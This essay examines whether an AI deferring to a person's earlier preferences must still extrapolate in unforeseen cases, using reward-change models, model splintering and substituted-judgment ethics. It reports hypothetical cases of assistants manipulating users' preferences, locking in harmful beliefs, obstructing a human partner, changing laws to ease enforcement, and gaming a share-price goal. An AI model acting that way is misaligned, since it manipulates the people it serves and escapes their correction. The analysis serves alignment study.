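# Why applying a person's earlier preferences to unforeseen situations already requires extrapolation

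## Why an AI might defer to a person's earlier preferences

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. Developers usually estimate someone's preferences from choices, ratings or instructions, then train a system to satisfy them. Most such methods treat the preferences of the system's principal, the person or group it acts for, as fixed. But people's preferences change over their lives, and an assistant they consult every day can contribute to that change.

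One proposed safeguard is to have the AI follow the preferences its principal held before the AI could influence them. The objection examined here is that a person's past preferences cover only the situations that person had thought about, so somebody has to work out what the earlier person would have said about anything new. This may not differ much from speculating about a person's "true" will, which supporters of the safeguard hoped to avoid.

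### Satisfying Alice by changing Alice

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. Even here, it is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier request or her later one.

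Now suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. In training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than reminding her to eat vegetables, so it soothes her. Alice keeps eating badly, no longer feels guilty, and is truly satisfied. By the end she endorses what happened, though at the beginning she would have found it horrifying and called it manipulation.

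Alice's satisfaction depends on both what she gets and what she wants, and an assistant that talks with her every day can change either. If changing what she wants is easier, training for satisfaction will favour that, even though nothing in the story has malfunctioned.

### A model in which the person can change

Researchers often describe an agent that acts over time with a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. In this model, the reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change and call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

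An added variable, θ (theta), represents the person's cognitive state, meaning everything in them that affects how they evaluate events, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences in the strict sense. Each θ has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. The AI's action affects the probabilities of both the world's next state and the person's next θ. Because the same event can score well under one θ and badly under another, somebody has to choose which reward function to use.

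One choice is to score each step by the person's cognitive state at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective and think it close to what recommender systems pursue when engineers train them on clicks. Another is to let the person as they were at the start score everything. This is the initial-reward objective:

$$U_{\text{IR}} = \sum_{0 \le t \le H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

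Here $t$ counts the steps, starting from 0, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps over which the AI plans. At step $t$, the world is in state $s_t$ and the AI takes action $a_t$, which leads to state $s_{t+1}$. The person's cognitive state at step 0 is $\theta_0$, so $R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score that the person, as they were at step 0, would give to the AI's taking $a_t$ in $s_t$ and bringing about $s_{t+1}$. The AI looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected value of the sum.

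In the real-time version, the AI's own actions help determine $\theta_t$, so the AI can raise its score by making the person easier to please. It cannot change $\theta_0$. If the assistant talks Alice out of her health worries on Tuesday, the burger it orders on Wednesday still gets the low score that the original Alice would have given it. Carroll and colleagues accept that this removes the "direct" incentive to change the person's mind, but they show that such an incentive can still arise in other ways.

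### Lock-in

The example of Bob has one state of the world and two cognitive states, "natural" and "influenced". At each step the AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to the natural one. Bob scores being shown a conspiracy theory at -100 when he is in the natural state and at 100 when he is in the influenced state.

Under the real-time objective, the first exposure has a reward of −100 and each later one has a reward of 100. These cancel over two steps, but over three or more, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. If Bob starts out natural, the initial-reward objective prevents this. Every exposure then has a reward of −100, even if the later Bob would welcome it, so the AI leaves him alone.

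But suppose that Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at step 0. Then $R_{\theta_0}$ assigns 100 to every exposure, and the best policy is to keep exposing him to conspiracy theories. If Bob returned by chance to his natural state, in which he doesn't want this exposure, the AI would try to make him a conspiracy theorist again, because his new preferences don't affect the reward. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because a locked-in Bob may repeat that he wants to stay as he is. They also give a more everyday example, in which a therapy chatbot is trained on the preferences of a client who currently endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot could keep encouraging those ways of thinking even if the client would have come to question them on his own.

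In Bob's case the lock-in is a by-product, because the AI is only supplying what the initial Bob rated highly. In a second example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked*, an AI deliberately preserves a preference. A human player initially cares only about the team's score and delivering finished plates. In the model, people come to like what they do, so carrying a single onion to the pot would move the player halfway towards caring only about onions. While passing the onions, the player considers carrying one back, which would require almost no effort and help the score. A robot that maximizes the initial-reward objective has reason to block the player. Fixing $\theta_0$ keeps the player's later preferences out of the evaluation, but they still govern what the player does next, which affects how the initial player would rate the outcome. The "direct"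 incentive that the objective removes is therefore fairly narrow.

### The would-be poet

Although the initial-reward objective can cause lock-in, it need not keep people near their original preferences. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit and name its main character after him. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would hate it.

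The initial Derek scores a poet's life highly, so the AI pushes him into it, which turns him into someone with an aversion to poetry. The AI then keeps encouraging him to continue, ignoring that the new Derek scores each further step at -10. Influence "away from" $\theta_0$ arises here because the outcome that the initial person values most happens to come with a different cognitive state. The mathematics doesn't limit the damage, because the AI's best policy stays the same if the -10 is replaced with any other negative number.

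Carroll and colleagues use these invented cases, with convenient numbers, to prove that such failures can exist. They don't estimate how common the failures would be. They also acknowledge how much the verdicts depend on the story around the numbers. In another example, Diana lies tired on the couch and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once energized, she does want nudges, including when she is tired. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, yet many people who would side with the natural Bob would side with the energized Diana, so no general formula applied to the rewards alone can give the answer they want in both cases.

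So the case for the initial-reward objective depends on how it compares with the alternatives, which also have problems. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including some that use the AI's inaction as a baseline or require improvement by the standards of every possible self. They find that each one either permits objectionable influence or is so cautious that it often recommends doing nothing. Against the specific danger in Alice's story, the initial self has the advantage that it really existed and the AI played no part in forming it.

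### What later work has made of the objective

Later research has mostly challenged the idea that $\theta_0$ is a single, well-defined thing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that aligning an AI with one person's reward function assumes that the person's preferences are static, complete and independent of context. Freezing the preferences at step 0 makes them static by stipulation, but they may still be incomplete or depend on context. The paper proposes aligning a general assistant with the standards of a good assistant instead of with preferences.

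To test how stable moral preferences are, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 choices, including six pairs that appeared twice, in shuffled order so that participants would not recognize them. Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, the answer to a repeated pair changed on average 6 to 20% of the time, and more often for pairs with many considerations on both sides. Some participants also came to rely on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. This could reflect fatigue or a view becoming more settled, and the choices alone are not enough to tell which. Keswani and colleagues say that whether an AI should then follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither depends on whether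 the change was legitimate or arbitrary.

The participants were laypeople deciding imaginary cases, and two weeks is a short time. But their answers changed between sessions even though no AI was influencing their opinions. A developer who interviewed a participant once and fixed the result as $\theta_0$ would have recorded some convictions and some chance answers, without knowing which were which.

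Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that preferences come in layers (momentary wants, practical goals, commitments bound up with identity, and abstract values) and that aligning an AI to a snapshot may misrepresent the longer-term layers. Citing decades of decision research, they also argue that asking people for their preferences partly creates the preferences they report. If so, whoever framed the questions has already influenced the initial reward function before any AI acts on it. Kanwal and Tran credit Carroll and colleagues with treating preference change as something to control, but add that alignment remains underdetermined until someone specifies which of a person's changing preferences should count.

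Part of Kanwal and Tran's answer is to require that the course of events be tolerable according to the person's final preferences. But in Alice's story, those are the preferences the assistant had the most opportunity to shape, so Kanwal and Tran also want constraints against manipulation. Earlier preferences, such as $\theta_0$ at the start of the timeline, need no such protection from the AI. Deferring to them therefore remains attractive as a safeguard, even to someone who doubts that it can be the whole of alignment.

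### The rival, and the argument against deferring

The main alternative is idealized extrapolation, which means working out what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer or were otherwise improved, and acting on that (the best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition"). Idealized extrapolation could avoid lock-in, because a better-informed Bob would presumably lose interest in conspiracy theories. People distrust it because nobody can meet the improved person and check what they want. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could ever reach the required states of mind. Wei Dai, commenting on *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano), describes two ways the process could fail. An AI might learn the wrong way to reflect on a person's behalf, or it might model the person's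 present mind incorrectly and so start from the wrong place. Christiano thinks idealized reflection is the best mechanism available, but grants that a person's reflective self could turn out selfish and opposed to the values the person has now.

An AI defers to a principal's earlier preferences when it acts on the record, meaning everything the principal said, chose or wrote about their preferences up to some fixed date. The alternatives are to act on what the principal wants now or would want after ideal reflection. Deferring looks safer because it starts from evidence.

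A record is much smaller than $R_{\theta_0}$. The formula needs a score for every possible combination of state, action and outcome, including ones the principal never considered. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as the output of the best available learning technique, applied to the question of how the person would currently evaluate any such combination, and in their analysis they assume that the answers are known. That is reasonable for them, since they want to show that problems remain even with full knowledge. An actual assistant doesn't know all the answers. Alice's record contains an instruction to refuse unhealthy food. Suppose that a new drug then becomes available that would cancel most of the harm fast food does her, and she asks for a burger. The argument against deferring is as follows.

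1. The record is silent on unforeseen cases. An unforeseen case is a choice whose options or context the principal had not considered at the time of the record, and Alice had never considered burgers taken with the drug. It may be that she had no preference about them at all: Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, a survey of the philosophical literature, note that it seems unlikely that anyone has determinate preferences over all possible comparisons.

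2. A verdict in an unforeseen case needs a counterfactual inference, that is, an answer to a question about what would have been so had something been different. The assistant has to ask what the earlier Alice would have said about the drug if someone had put the case to her. The move from the record to such a verdict is the interpretive step.

3. This inference is of the kind that idealized extrapolation uses. To put the case to the earlier Alice, the assistant has to imagine her knowing about the drug, and an Alice who knows more than she did is already an improved Alice.

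4. Whoever performs the interpretive step can capture the principal. Capture means that the AI, or whoever shapes it, comes to decide what counts as the principal's will while appearing to serve it. The interpreter will usually be the assistant itself, the same system whose influence over Alice was the reason for consulting her earlier preferences in the first place.

Claims three and four are the contested ones. Against claim three, a defender of deference can say that imagining the earlier Alice with one new fact about a drug changes her far less than imagining her wiser, and that the size of the change matters more than the form the two questions share. The dispute over claim four is about how much power room for interpretation gives the interpreter. It gives some, but the amount depends on how tightly the record limits the possible readings and on who else can check the interpreter's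 reading.

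## Where a record of preferences is silent

A record of preferences doesn't cover unforeseen cases, but this matters only if some of the gaps affect decisions that people would want an AI to get right. It also matters whether the person had a preference at the time and didn't state it, or had no preference at all.

### Four kinds of silence

Some options did not exist when the principal made the record. Alice couldn't have mentioned burgers taken with a drug that hadn't been invented. But the record can still cover a new option. If a restaurant opens next year with a greasy burger that nobody has tasted before, her instruction to refuse unhealthy food applies to it. People give general instructions so they don't have to list every option. The drug is different because fast food harmed Alice in every case she knew, and the drug changes that.

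A familiar option can also come up in a changed context. Suppose there is no drug, but Alice falls ill and loses so much weight that her doctor wants her to eat anything she can keep down. She knew all about fast food when she ruled it out, but she didn't have this situation in mind. An assistant could easily miss this, because her instruction, read literally, still applies.

A new option can separate two meanings that a person had treated as one. Alice used "unhealthy" for food of a certain kind (greasy, salty, fried) and also for food that damaged her health. As long as the same foods fit both meanings, she had no reason to say which she meant. The drug gives her the new option of eating food that is unhealthy in one sense but not the other.

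Finally, the principal may have had no view on the matter. In all the cases so far, the earlier Alice could have had a preference that she never stated. She may have objected only to the harm, but she may also never have asked herself whether she also wanted to become someone who eats differently, and nothing in her mind settled it.

The initial-reward objective cannot represent any of these gaps, because the learning technique that supplies $R_{\theta_0}$ outputs a number for every case, whether or not the person had a view. Carroll and colleagues rely on such a technique because they doubt that anyone could access a person's "true reward function", if one exists. The numbers for unrecorded cases therefore depend partly on the technique. Existing techniques generally assume that people know all the relevant facts and that the better they think an option is, the more likely they are to choose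 it, so such a technique may infer from a weak chess player's moves that the player wants to lose.

If situations differed in only 20 yes-or-no respects, there would still be 1,048,576 possible situations, and someone who judged a thousand of them would have covered less than 0.1%. Most of the others will never arise, or will resemble a recorded one so closely that nobody would hesitate. The difficult cases are the few that do arise and could reasonably be decided either way.

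### Ana's record

A reading is a complete ranking of options that agrees with everything in the record. A record usually has more than one reading.

Over several years, Ana has told her assistant how she wants her mother cared for. She was happy whenever her mother stayed at home and relatives or neighbours looked after her, and she turned down every proposal to move her mother into an institution full of strangers. Let H be 1 if her mother is at home and 0 otherwise, and let F be 1 if her mother is with familiar people and 0 otherwise. Every arrangement in the record had either both features, which Ana rated 10, or neither, which she rated 0.

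The relatives and neighbours can no longer manage, and two new arrangements are possible. A care robot could look after the mother in her own house, where she would hardly see anyone she knows. Or she could move to a care home where several of her old friends live. The table shows how the old and new arrangements score under three readings.

| Arrangement | H | F | 10F | 10H | 5F + 5H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
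| At home with relatives or neighbours (in the record) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Institution full of strangers (in the record) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Care robot at home | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Care home where old friends live | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

All three readings match Ana's ratings exactly. On 10F, the care home is as good as the old arrangement and the robot is as bad as the institution. On 10H it is the other way round, and on 5F + 5H the care home and the robot are equally good.

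Any formula aF + bH fits the record as long as a + b = 10. The care home scores higher than the robot if a is greater than b, but the record fixes only their sum. More cases in which H and F went together would not help. If Ana had rated even one case where the two differed, such as a nurse her mother had never met coming to the house, that rating would give b, and therefore a.

That assumes the two features add up, which they may not. If Ana valued her mother's being at home only when there was familiar company, the score is 10 × H × F and both new arrangements get 0. They still tie, as they do with 5F + 5H, but now neither is better than the institution, so Ana would have a strong reason to spend money on keeping the old arrangement going.

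### Model splintering

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what has happened to Ana's idea of good care. He argues in *Reward splintering for AI design* that most labels, such as "happiness" or "human being", describe bundles of correlated features, and that a label applies less well when those features stop occurring together. Happy people are living beings with a continuous identity who usually smile, feel content and say in surveys that they are happy. Someone with frozen facial muscles can't smile but can certainly be happy. It is harder to say whether the label truly applies to people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, or to a simple program that prints "I am happy" for ever. Armstrong's instinct is to include the people with amnesia and exclude the program, but he regards this as a judgement call.

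A psychologist who only uses the word "happiness" to describe people can pick whichever definition is most useful. The choice matters more for an AI whose goal is to increase happiness. If the definition excludes people with amnesia, the AI could freely sacrifice their happiness to other goals. Armstrong calls it reward splintering when the labels that define an AI's goal no longer apply to the same cases.

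In one of his examples, an AI gets a reward of 1 when a user clicks "I'm happy with that interaction" and 0 when the user clicks "I'm disappointed with that interaction". It learns that users who click the happy button have almost always smiled. Its goal could now be clicks or smiles, but this makes no practical difference while more of one means more of the other. The difference begins to matter when smiling users leave before the survey or bored users click at random. Similarly, Ana's assistant could have followed 10H or 10F for years without Ana or anyone else noticing which.

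Armstrong also proposes a way to measure how far the candidates have come apart. Give each candidate reward function $r$ a weight $f(r)$, which is higher the better $r$ fits the labelled data and the simpler it is. Let $m(r)$ be the highest score the AI could expect if $r$ were its goal. The measure is

$$\sum_r f(r)\,m(r) - m\Big(\sum_r f(r)\,r\Big)$$

The first term is the average score if the AI could pursue each candidate separately, and the second is the best score a single plan can achieve on their weighted mixture. Suppose Ana's three readings each have a weight of one third, and the only choices are the robot and the care home. The readings' best scores are 10, 10 and 5, an average of about 8.3. Both arrangements score 5 on the mixture, so the measure is about 3.3. If the old arrangement were still available, every reading would give it 10 and the measure would be 0. Only the options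 differ between the two calculations, so whether the gap in the record matters depends on which options Ana has. An AI could respond to a high value by asking a question or acting more cautiously.

A record can also have a gap because two features never occurred together, unlike H and F in Ana's record, which always did. Armstrong imagines an AI that works as both a police officer and a social worker. In some training cases it got a reward for making people happy, and in others for enforcing the law, but no case involved both. The data therefore don't show what it should do when enforcing the law would make someone miserable.

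Learning more can sometimes close such a gap. The AI might work out that its programmers' approval explained both rewards, and then ask what they would approve of when the two conflict. Similarly, if all of Ana's ratings turned out to depend on how safe her mother felt, the assistant would only have to find out where her mother would feel safer, which is a question about her mother and not about Ana's values.

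An AI can also cause the splintering itself. Suppose an AI is rewarded for enforcing the law. While it is weak, it has to work with existing laws. Once it is powerful enough to influence legislation, it could improve enforcement by getting the law changed to something easier to enforce. The people who rewarded it never had to consider that possibility.

### Unstated and undefined preferences

Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that aren't fully defined. More questions can bring out an unstated preference. People may still answer when their preference isn't fully defined, but they aren't reporting a preference they already had.

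*Beyond the human training distribution* uses a strange story to put readers in this position. Developers train an AI chief executive to raise a company's share price, but it switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue. It hands out prototypes at the shareholders' meeting. As the AI planned, the public is appalled, the government bans further production and the company closes, leaving the shareholders with the only such bears in existence, which bring them status, listen sympathetically and manage their social media accounts very well.

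Comparing the benefits of owning a bear with the lost value of the shares is unusual, but one can at least try to put numbers on it. Whether it was right to make the bears at all is a harder question. Armstrong uses "human training distribution" to mean the real and imagined situations about which people have firm or vague preferences, and few people have ever thought about semi-sentient teddy bears. People will probably judge by analogy, for example with keeping pets, using human tissue, or the relation between master and servant. Armstrong thinks the verdict may depend on which analogy comes to mind first and how the person heard about the case.

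This is a problem for anyone who wants to act on what an earlier person would have said. If she would have approved after thinking of pets and objected after thinking of servants, "what she would have said" has no single answer. Armstrong describes values in such cases as "under- (but not un-)defined", because people seldom extend them in disastrous ways. For instance, they hardly ever conclude that the AI ought to hack the stock ticker. He is also fairly optimistic that an AI could learn to extend values a short step at a time.

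The stakes can be much higher than in the story of the bears. Another of Armstrong's morally underdefined situations is the invention of imperfect digital copies of human brains. These could end death, but with altered personalities or lost memories. People have no settled view of how much alteration would be acceptable, and a wrong decision could be catastrophic.

It is often impossible to tell from the record alone whether a preference was unstated or undefined. An Ana who always cared about familiar company but never had occasion to say so would have left the same ratings as an Ana who never distinguished company from place. If an assistant chose the robot, it would be mistaken about what the first Ana preferred. The second Ana had no preference to be mistaken about, so the assistant would be making the decision for her.

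### A conversation that is also brainwashing

Someone who favours deferring to earlier preferences might accept all this and try to protect the most important preference by having the principal state it outright. For example, before the assistant has influenced her at all, Alice could tell it never to manipulate her.

In *New circumstances, new values?* (2017), Armstrong raised a difficulty for applying earlier preferences to unforeseen situations. Few people object to a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, while most think it is wrong to brainwash others into perfect obedience. At the time, no human could brainwash most people by talking to them for ten minutes, but Armstrong thought an AI might be able to. He noted that people have fallen in love in less time, and that nobody knows how hard it is to rewrite someone's goals.

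If a conversation can be both pleasant and brainwashing, the methods and effects that Alice associates with manipulation no longer occur together, just as the parts of Ana's idea of good care no longer did. All of Alice's friendly chats have left her goals more or less intact, and what she would call brainwashing involved pressure, isolation or force. Her objection to brainwashing could have been to the methods, the effect or some combination. Armstrong concludes that people's stated and revealed preferences won't be enough to rely on. They mostly indicate that a ten-minute conversation is fine, and it is hard to tell how much of this approval depends on what people expect the conversation to do to them.

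The extreme case is fairly easy, since almost anyone would judge a conversation that left them a willing slave by its effect. Less dramatic cases are harder. Suppose the assistant that soothed Alice's worries about her health did so in short, friendly conversations that contained no lies. By the end she no longer wanted something she had wanted at the start, but the same can happen when a good friend talks someone out of a needless worry. "Never manipulate me" doesn't make clear whether such conversations are allowed, so Alice's assistant would have to interpret the instruction she gave to limit its influence.

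### Grue and quus

Philosophers have long recognized that finite evidence fits many conflicting generalizations. Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains with a gemologist whose notebook lists only green emeralds. Goodman defines a thing as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald in the notebook is both green and grue, so the notes support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, the next one first examined after t will be blue.

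One objection is that "grue" is an artificial word whose definition mentions a time. Goodman replied that this depends on the language one starts from. People whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (grue with the colours exchanged) would have to mention a time to define "green".

Saul Kripke made a similar argument about meaning in a book on Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives a version in which someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, the answer should have been 5. All the person's earlier sums fit both operations. If the person mentions a general rule they learned at school, the sceptic asks what they took the words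 of that rule to mean. Saying that they would have given the ordinary sum if asked doesn't help, because the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only at numbers too large for the person to have any disposition to add. Kripke thinks it isn't enough that addition is the simpler hypothesis, either. Simplicity may help someone choose between two accounts of a fact, but the sceptic doubts that there is a fact about what the person meant.

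Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. Most people would say that some ways of continuing from finite evidence are better than others, even if they can't say why. Goodman's answer was that "green" is better "entrenched" than "grue" because people have used it in far more predictions. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) discusses another possible answer, that grue is an unnatural property.

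Either answer would rule out a great many readings of Ana's record, including "10F until the end of the year and 10H after that", which fits all her ratings but which no sensible interpreter would consider. The fact that any record fits infinitely many readings is therefore a weak argument against deferring to earlier preferences. Any instruction Ana gives this morning also fits infinitely many readings, and nobody thinks that makes her present wishes impossible to follow.

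But naturalness doesn't decide between 10F and 10H. "At home" and "with familiar people" are both ordinary descriptions that people have used for centuries, and both name things a daughter might care about. Goodman called a hypothesis in this situation "nonprojectible". It conflicts with another hypothesis, the evidence supports both and contradicts neither, and neither has better entrenched terms. Simplicity doesn't decide between the two formulas either, because they are equally simple. At most it counts against 5F + 5H, and even if Armstrong's measure gave that reading less weight, the robot and the care home would still have equal scores in the mixture.

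A fuller record might settle the matter, because people usually give reasons as well as ratings. If Ana had mentioned that her mother panics when a stranger tries to bathe her, 10F would become much more plausible, and if she had said that her mother gets lost anywhere but in her own rooms, 10H would. The example leaves out such remarks, which makes the gap look worse than it often is. Without such remarks, the assistant could still guess that most daughters would choose the old friends over the old house. That may well be true, but it is evidence about other people's preferences, and Ana's record doesn't show whether she shared them.

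## How an answer is inferred for a case the record does not cover

Ana's assistant has to recommend either the robot or the care home, and her record mentions neither. The obvious way to stay faithful to the earlier Ana is to work out what she would have said if asked. That question has an answer only once someone specifies how she would have been asked.

### Five settings

The same problem arises in medical ethics when patients can't decide for themselves. Under the "substituted judgment standard", whoever decides for such a patient should make the decision the patient would have made if competent. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, object that the standard, as usually stated, gives little or no guidance because it doesn't specify how competent to imagine the patient being, or what else to imagine about the patient's outlook and circumstances.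 In Ana's case, the assistant needs five settings.

1. Which earlier self answers. Ana's record covers several years, during which her mother grew frailer. In the first year she might have found a robot absurd, and in the last, after many bad nights, she might have welcomed one. Even on a single day the answer could depend on her state, as it did for Diana, who wanted nudges to exercise only once she had energy.

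2. Which new facts she learns. She has to hear at least that care robots exist. She could also hear how often they drop people, what they cost and how her mother has been since.

3. How the questioner describes the options. "A machine that lets your mother stay in her own house" and "a house where your mother sees hardly anyone but a machine" can describe the same arrangement.

4. How long she thinks, and with what help. She could answer on the spot, or after a week of talking to her brother, her mother's doctor or an AI.

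5. What counts as her answer if it keeps changing, or if she says "I don't know". The assistant could take the most frequent answer, fall back on a default or treat the case as undecided.

The last setting has caused trouble in the many studies that test how well relatives predict what patients would want. Johansson and Broström point out that a significant number of these studies counted replies that expressed only uncertainty as predictions that the patient would want treatment, because doctors treat by default unless someone refuses. They call this a confusion. Treating by default may be a sensible way to act on "I don't know", but it isn't a prediction of what the patient would have said.

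Recorded answers have settings too. Ana turned down an institution on a certain day, knowing certain things, after somebody had described the place to her in a certain way. These settings are already fixed, so nobody has to choose them. Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, distinguishes carrying out a decision that the patient made while competent from making the decision that the patient would make now. An assistant can do the first whenever the record contains a decision. The record contains no decision about the robot, so the assistant can only do the second, and somebody has to choose the settings.

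### The most similar world

The best-known account of counterfactuals goes back to the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. In *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), Stalnaker starts from how people decide whether they believe an if-sentence. They add the "if" part to their beliefs hypothetically, adjust whatever else they must to stay consistent, and then check whether the rest of the sentence holds. To explain when such a sentence is true, he uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If A had been so, B would have been so" is true if B holds in the world where A holds and everything else differs as little as possible from the actual world. Lewis allows several worlds to be equally close and requires B to hold in all of them.

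On this account, evidence can bear on a counterfactual, so the interpretive step needn't be pure invention. Stalnaker wonders what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday. The world he imagines has the same boss with the same habits, so he can learn something about it by asking the secretary what mood the boss was in. Similarly, if Ana once refused a stairlift as too dangerous but accepted it after seeing the test results, that is evidence of how she would have responded to a robot.

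But what counts as a small difference depends on which similarities matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) discusses a pair of sentences from the philosopher W. V. Quine. One says that if Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, and the other says he would have used catapults. People discussing his brutality will say the bomb, which means keeping his character and updating his knowledge of weapons, while people discussing his choice of weapons may say catapults. Stalnaker accepts that all the facts, together with the formal rules for "if", may not settle such a sentence. He calls choosing among the remaining possibilities the "pragmatic problem", and leaves it to the context and purpose of the conversation.

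Ana's case is like Caesar's. Suppose she believed care robots often drop people. The least different world in which someone asks her about the robot is arguably one where she still believes this and says no. To reach a world where she knows the true risk, the assistant has to change the "if" part to "if someone had asked her and told her the risk". The theory can be applied to either sentence, but it gives no reason to prefer one.

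Adding more facts can change the answer again. If Ana heard that the robot was safe, she might accept it. If she also heard that the manufacturer was about to go bankrupt and would stop all repairs, she might refuse. If she then heard that another firm would take over the repairs, she might accept after all. Philosophers call such a series a Sobel sequence, and it has no natural last step.

Imagining that a patient can answer a question sometimes changes the condition the question is about. Nagasawa, in *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals* (2008), discusses Brother Fox, an 83-year-old priest who fell into a coma during a hernia operation. Fox had said that doctors may withdraw a respirator only from a patient who is deeply unconscious and beyond hope. The judge asked what Fox would choose if he became competent for a moment. But a competent Fox would be conscious, so his rule would forbid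 withdrawing the respirator. Nagasawa, who takes this objection from the philosopher Edward Wierenga, answers it by imagining a world where Fox is competent and asking him there what he would choose for the actual world, where he is in a coma.

The question about Ana needs to be corrected in the same way. While relatives and neighbours could still manage, she would have said that her mother didn't need a robot. The assistant has to imagine how Ana, as she was then, would judge the circumstances that arose later.

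Nagasawa thinks that even the repaired question sometimes has no usable answer. John Storar, a 52-year-old man with terminal cancer, had a profound lifelong disability and had never been able to decide about treatment. A judge concluded that Storar would have preferred to stop his blood transfusions. The New York Court of Appeals thought it unrealistic to ask what he would have wanted, and cited an expert witness who had compared the question to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" Nagasawa also objects to the question, because nobody can tell which of the worlds where Storar could decide is most like the actual one. If two are equally close, he might consent in one and refuse in the other. On Lewis's account, "he would have consented" and "he would have refused" are then both false. Stalnaker's theory requires a single closest world, so one of the two sentences is true,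 but nothing about Storar determines which.

Ana's preferences are far easier to interpret, because she has left years of evidence. But if she never distinguished company from place, she has left no more evidence on that point than Storar did. Nagasawa notes that people often turn to the patient's best interests in such cases. An assistant could do the same for Ana, but then it would no longer be deferring to her earlier preferences.

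*Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making* criticizes these possible-world repairs on a different ground, that they reflect too little understanding of why it matters morally what the patient would have decided. This seems right for Ana too. Someone who consults her earlier self in order to promote what she valued has reason to correct her factual mistakes, and so will look for the nearest world in which she knows the risk. Someone who thinks people are entitled to decide by their own judgment, mistakes included, has reason to look instead for the nearest world in which she answers with the beliefs she actually had.

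### How the facts change the verdict

Suppose the assistant has somehow established that 10H is the right reading, so that Ana cared about her mother's being at home and not about company. The robot then scores 10 and the care home 0. But Ana also feared that a machine would drop her mother, a loss she would have put at 300 on the same scale. She thought the risk was 5%. The robot's expected score is therefore

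$$10 - 0.05 \times 300 = -5,$$

which is worse than the care home. In fact the risk is only 0.1%, which gives

$$10 - 0.001 \times 300 = 9.7,$$

and now the robot is much better. Ana's record is the same in both calculations, and so are the values of staying at home and of avoiding a fall. The verdict flips because the assistant has replaced one probability with another.

The answer changes at a risk of about 3.3%, where the expected loss is exactly 10. If every study's estimate were well below that, the assistant wouldn't need a precise figure. But if credible estimates ranged from 1% to 6%, where Ana's mother lived would depend on which study the assistant used.

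Most people would probably use the true risk here, because Ana wanted her mother to be safe and didn't want to act on a mistake about how to achieve that. Where the corrections should stop is less clear. The figure of 300 may partly reflect a belief about how badly a fall would injure her mother, as well as Ana's values. If falls from this machine caused only bruises and Ana would have put that loss at 30, the robot would score 8.5 even at her own estimate of the risk. An assistant that corrected the probability and left the 300 alone would treat one of her beliefs as a mistake and another as part of her values.

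### Ends and means

The correction also assumes that Ana objected to machines because they might drop her mother. Suppose she objected instead because she found it degrading for a machine to handle her mother, and that this counted for −15. The robot would again score 10 − 15 = −5, and Ana would have turned it down just as firmly, but making the robot safer would not change the score.

In the first version, Ana avoided machines to keep her mother safe, while in the second she wanted to avoid them for its own sake. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish derived preferences, like the first, from fundamental ones, like the second. Someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets will prefer the left one on learning that it is the winning ticket, but their preference for winning stays the same. New information should change derived preferences and can leave fundamental ones as they were, so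 an assistant that updates Ana's earlier preferences has to know which are which.

Choices alone often don't show what a person prefers, because what they reveal depends on what the person believed. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) simulates people walking to restaurants. One walker takes a long route to a vegetarian café, avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route. She may be avoiding temptation, or, if she doesn't know that the noodle shop is closed, she may have set out for noodles and settled for the café. In another example, someone eats doughnuts on two days out of three. A model that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, while a model that leaves temptation out infers a preference for doughnuts.

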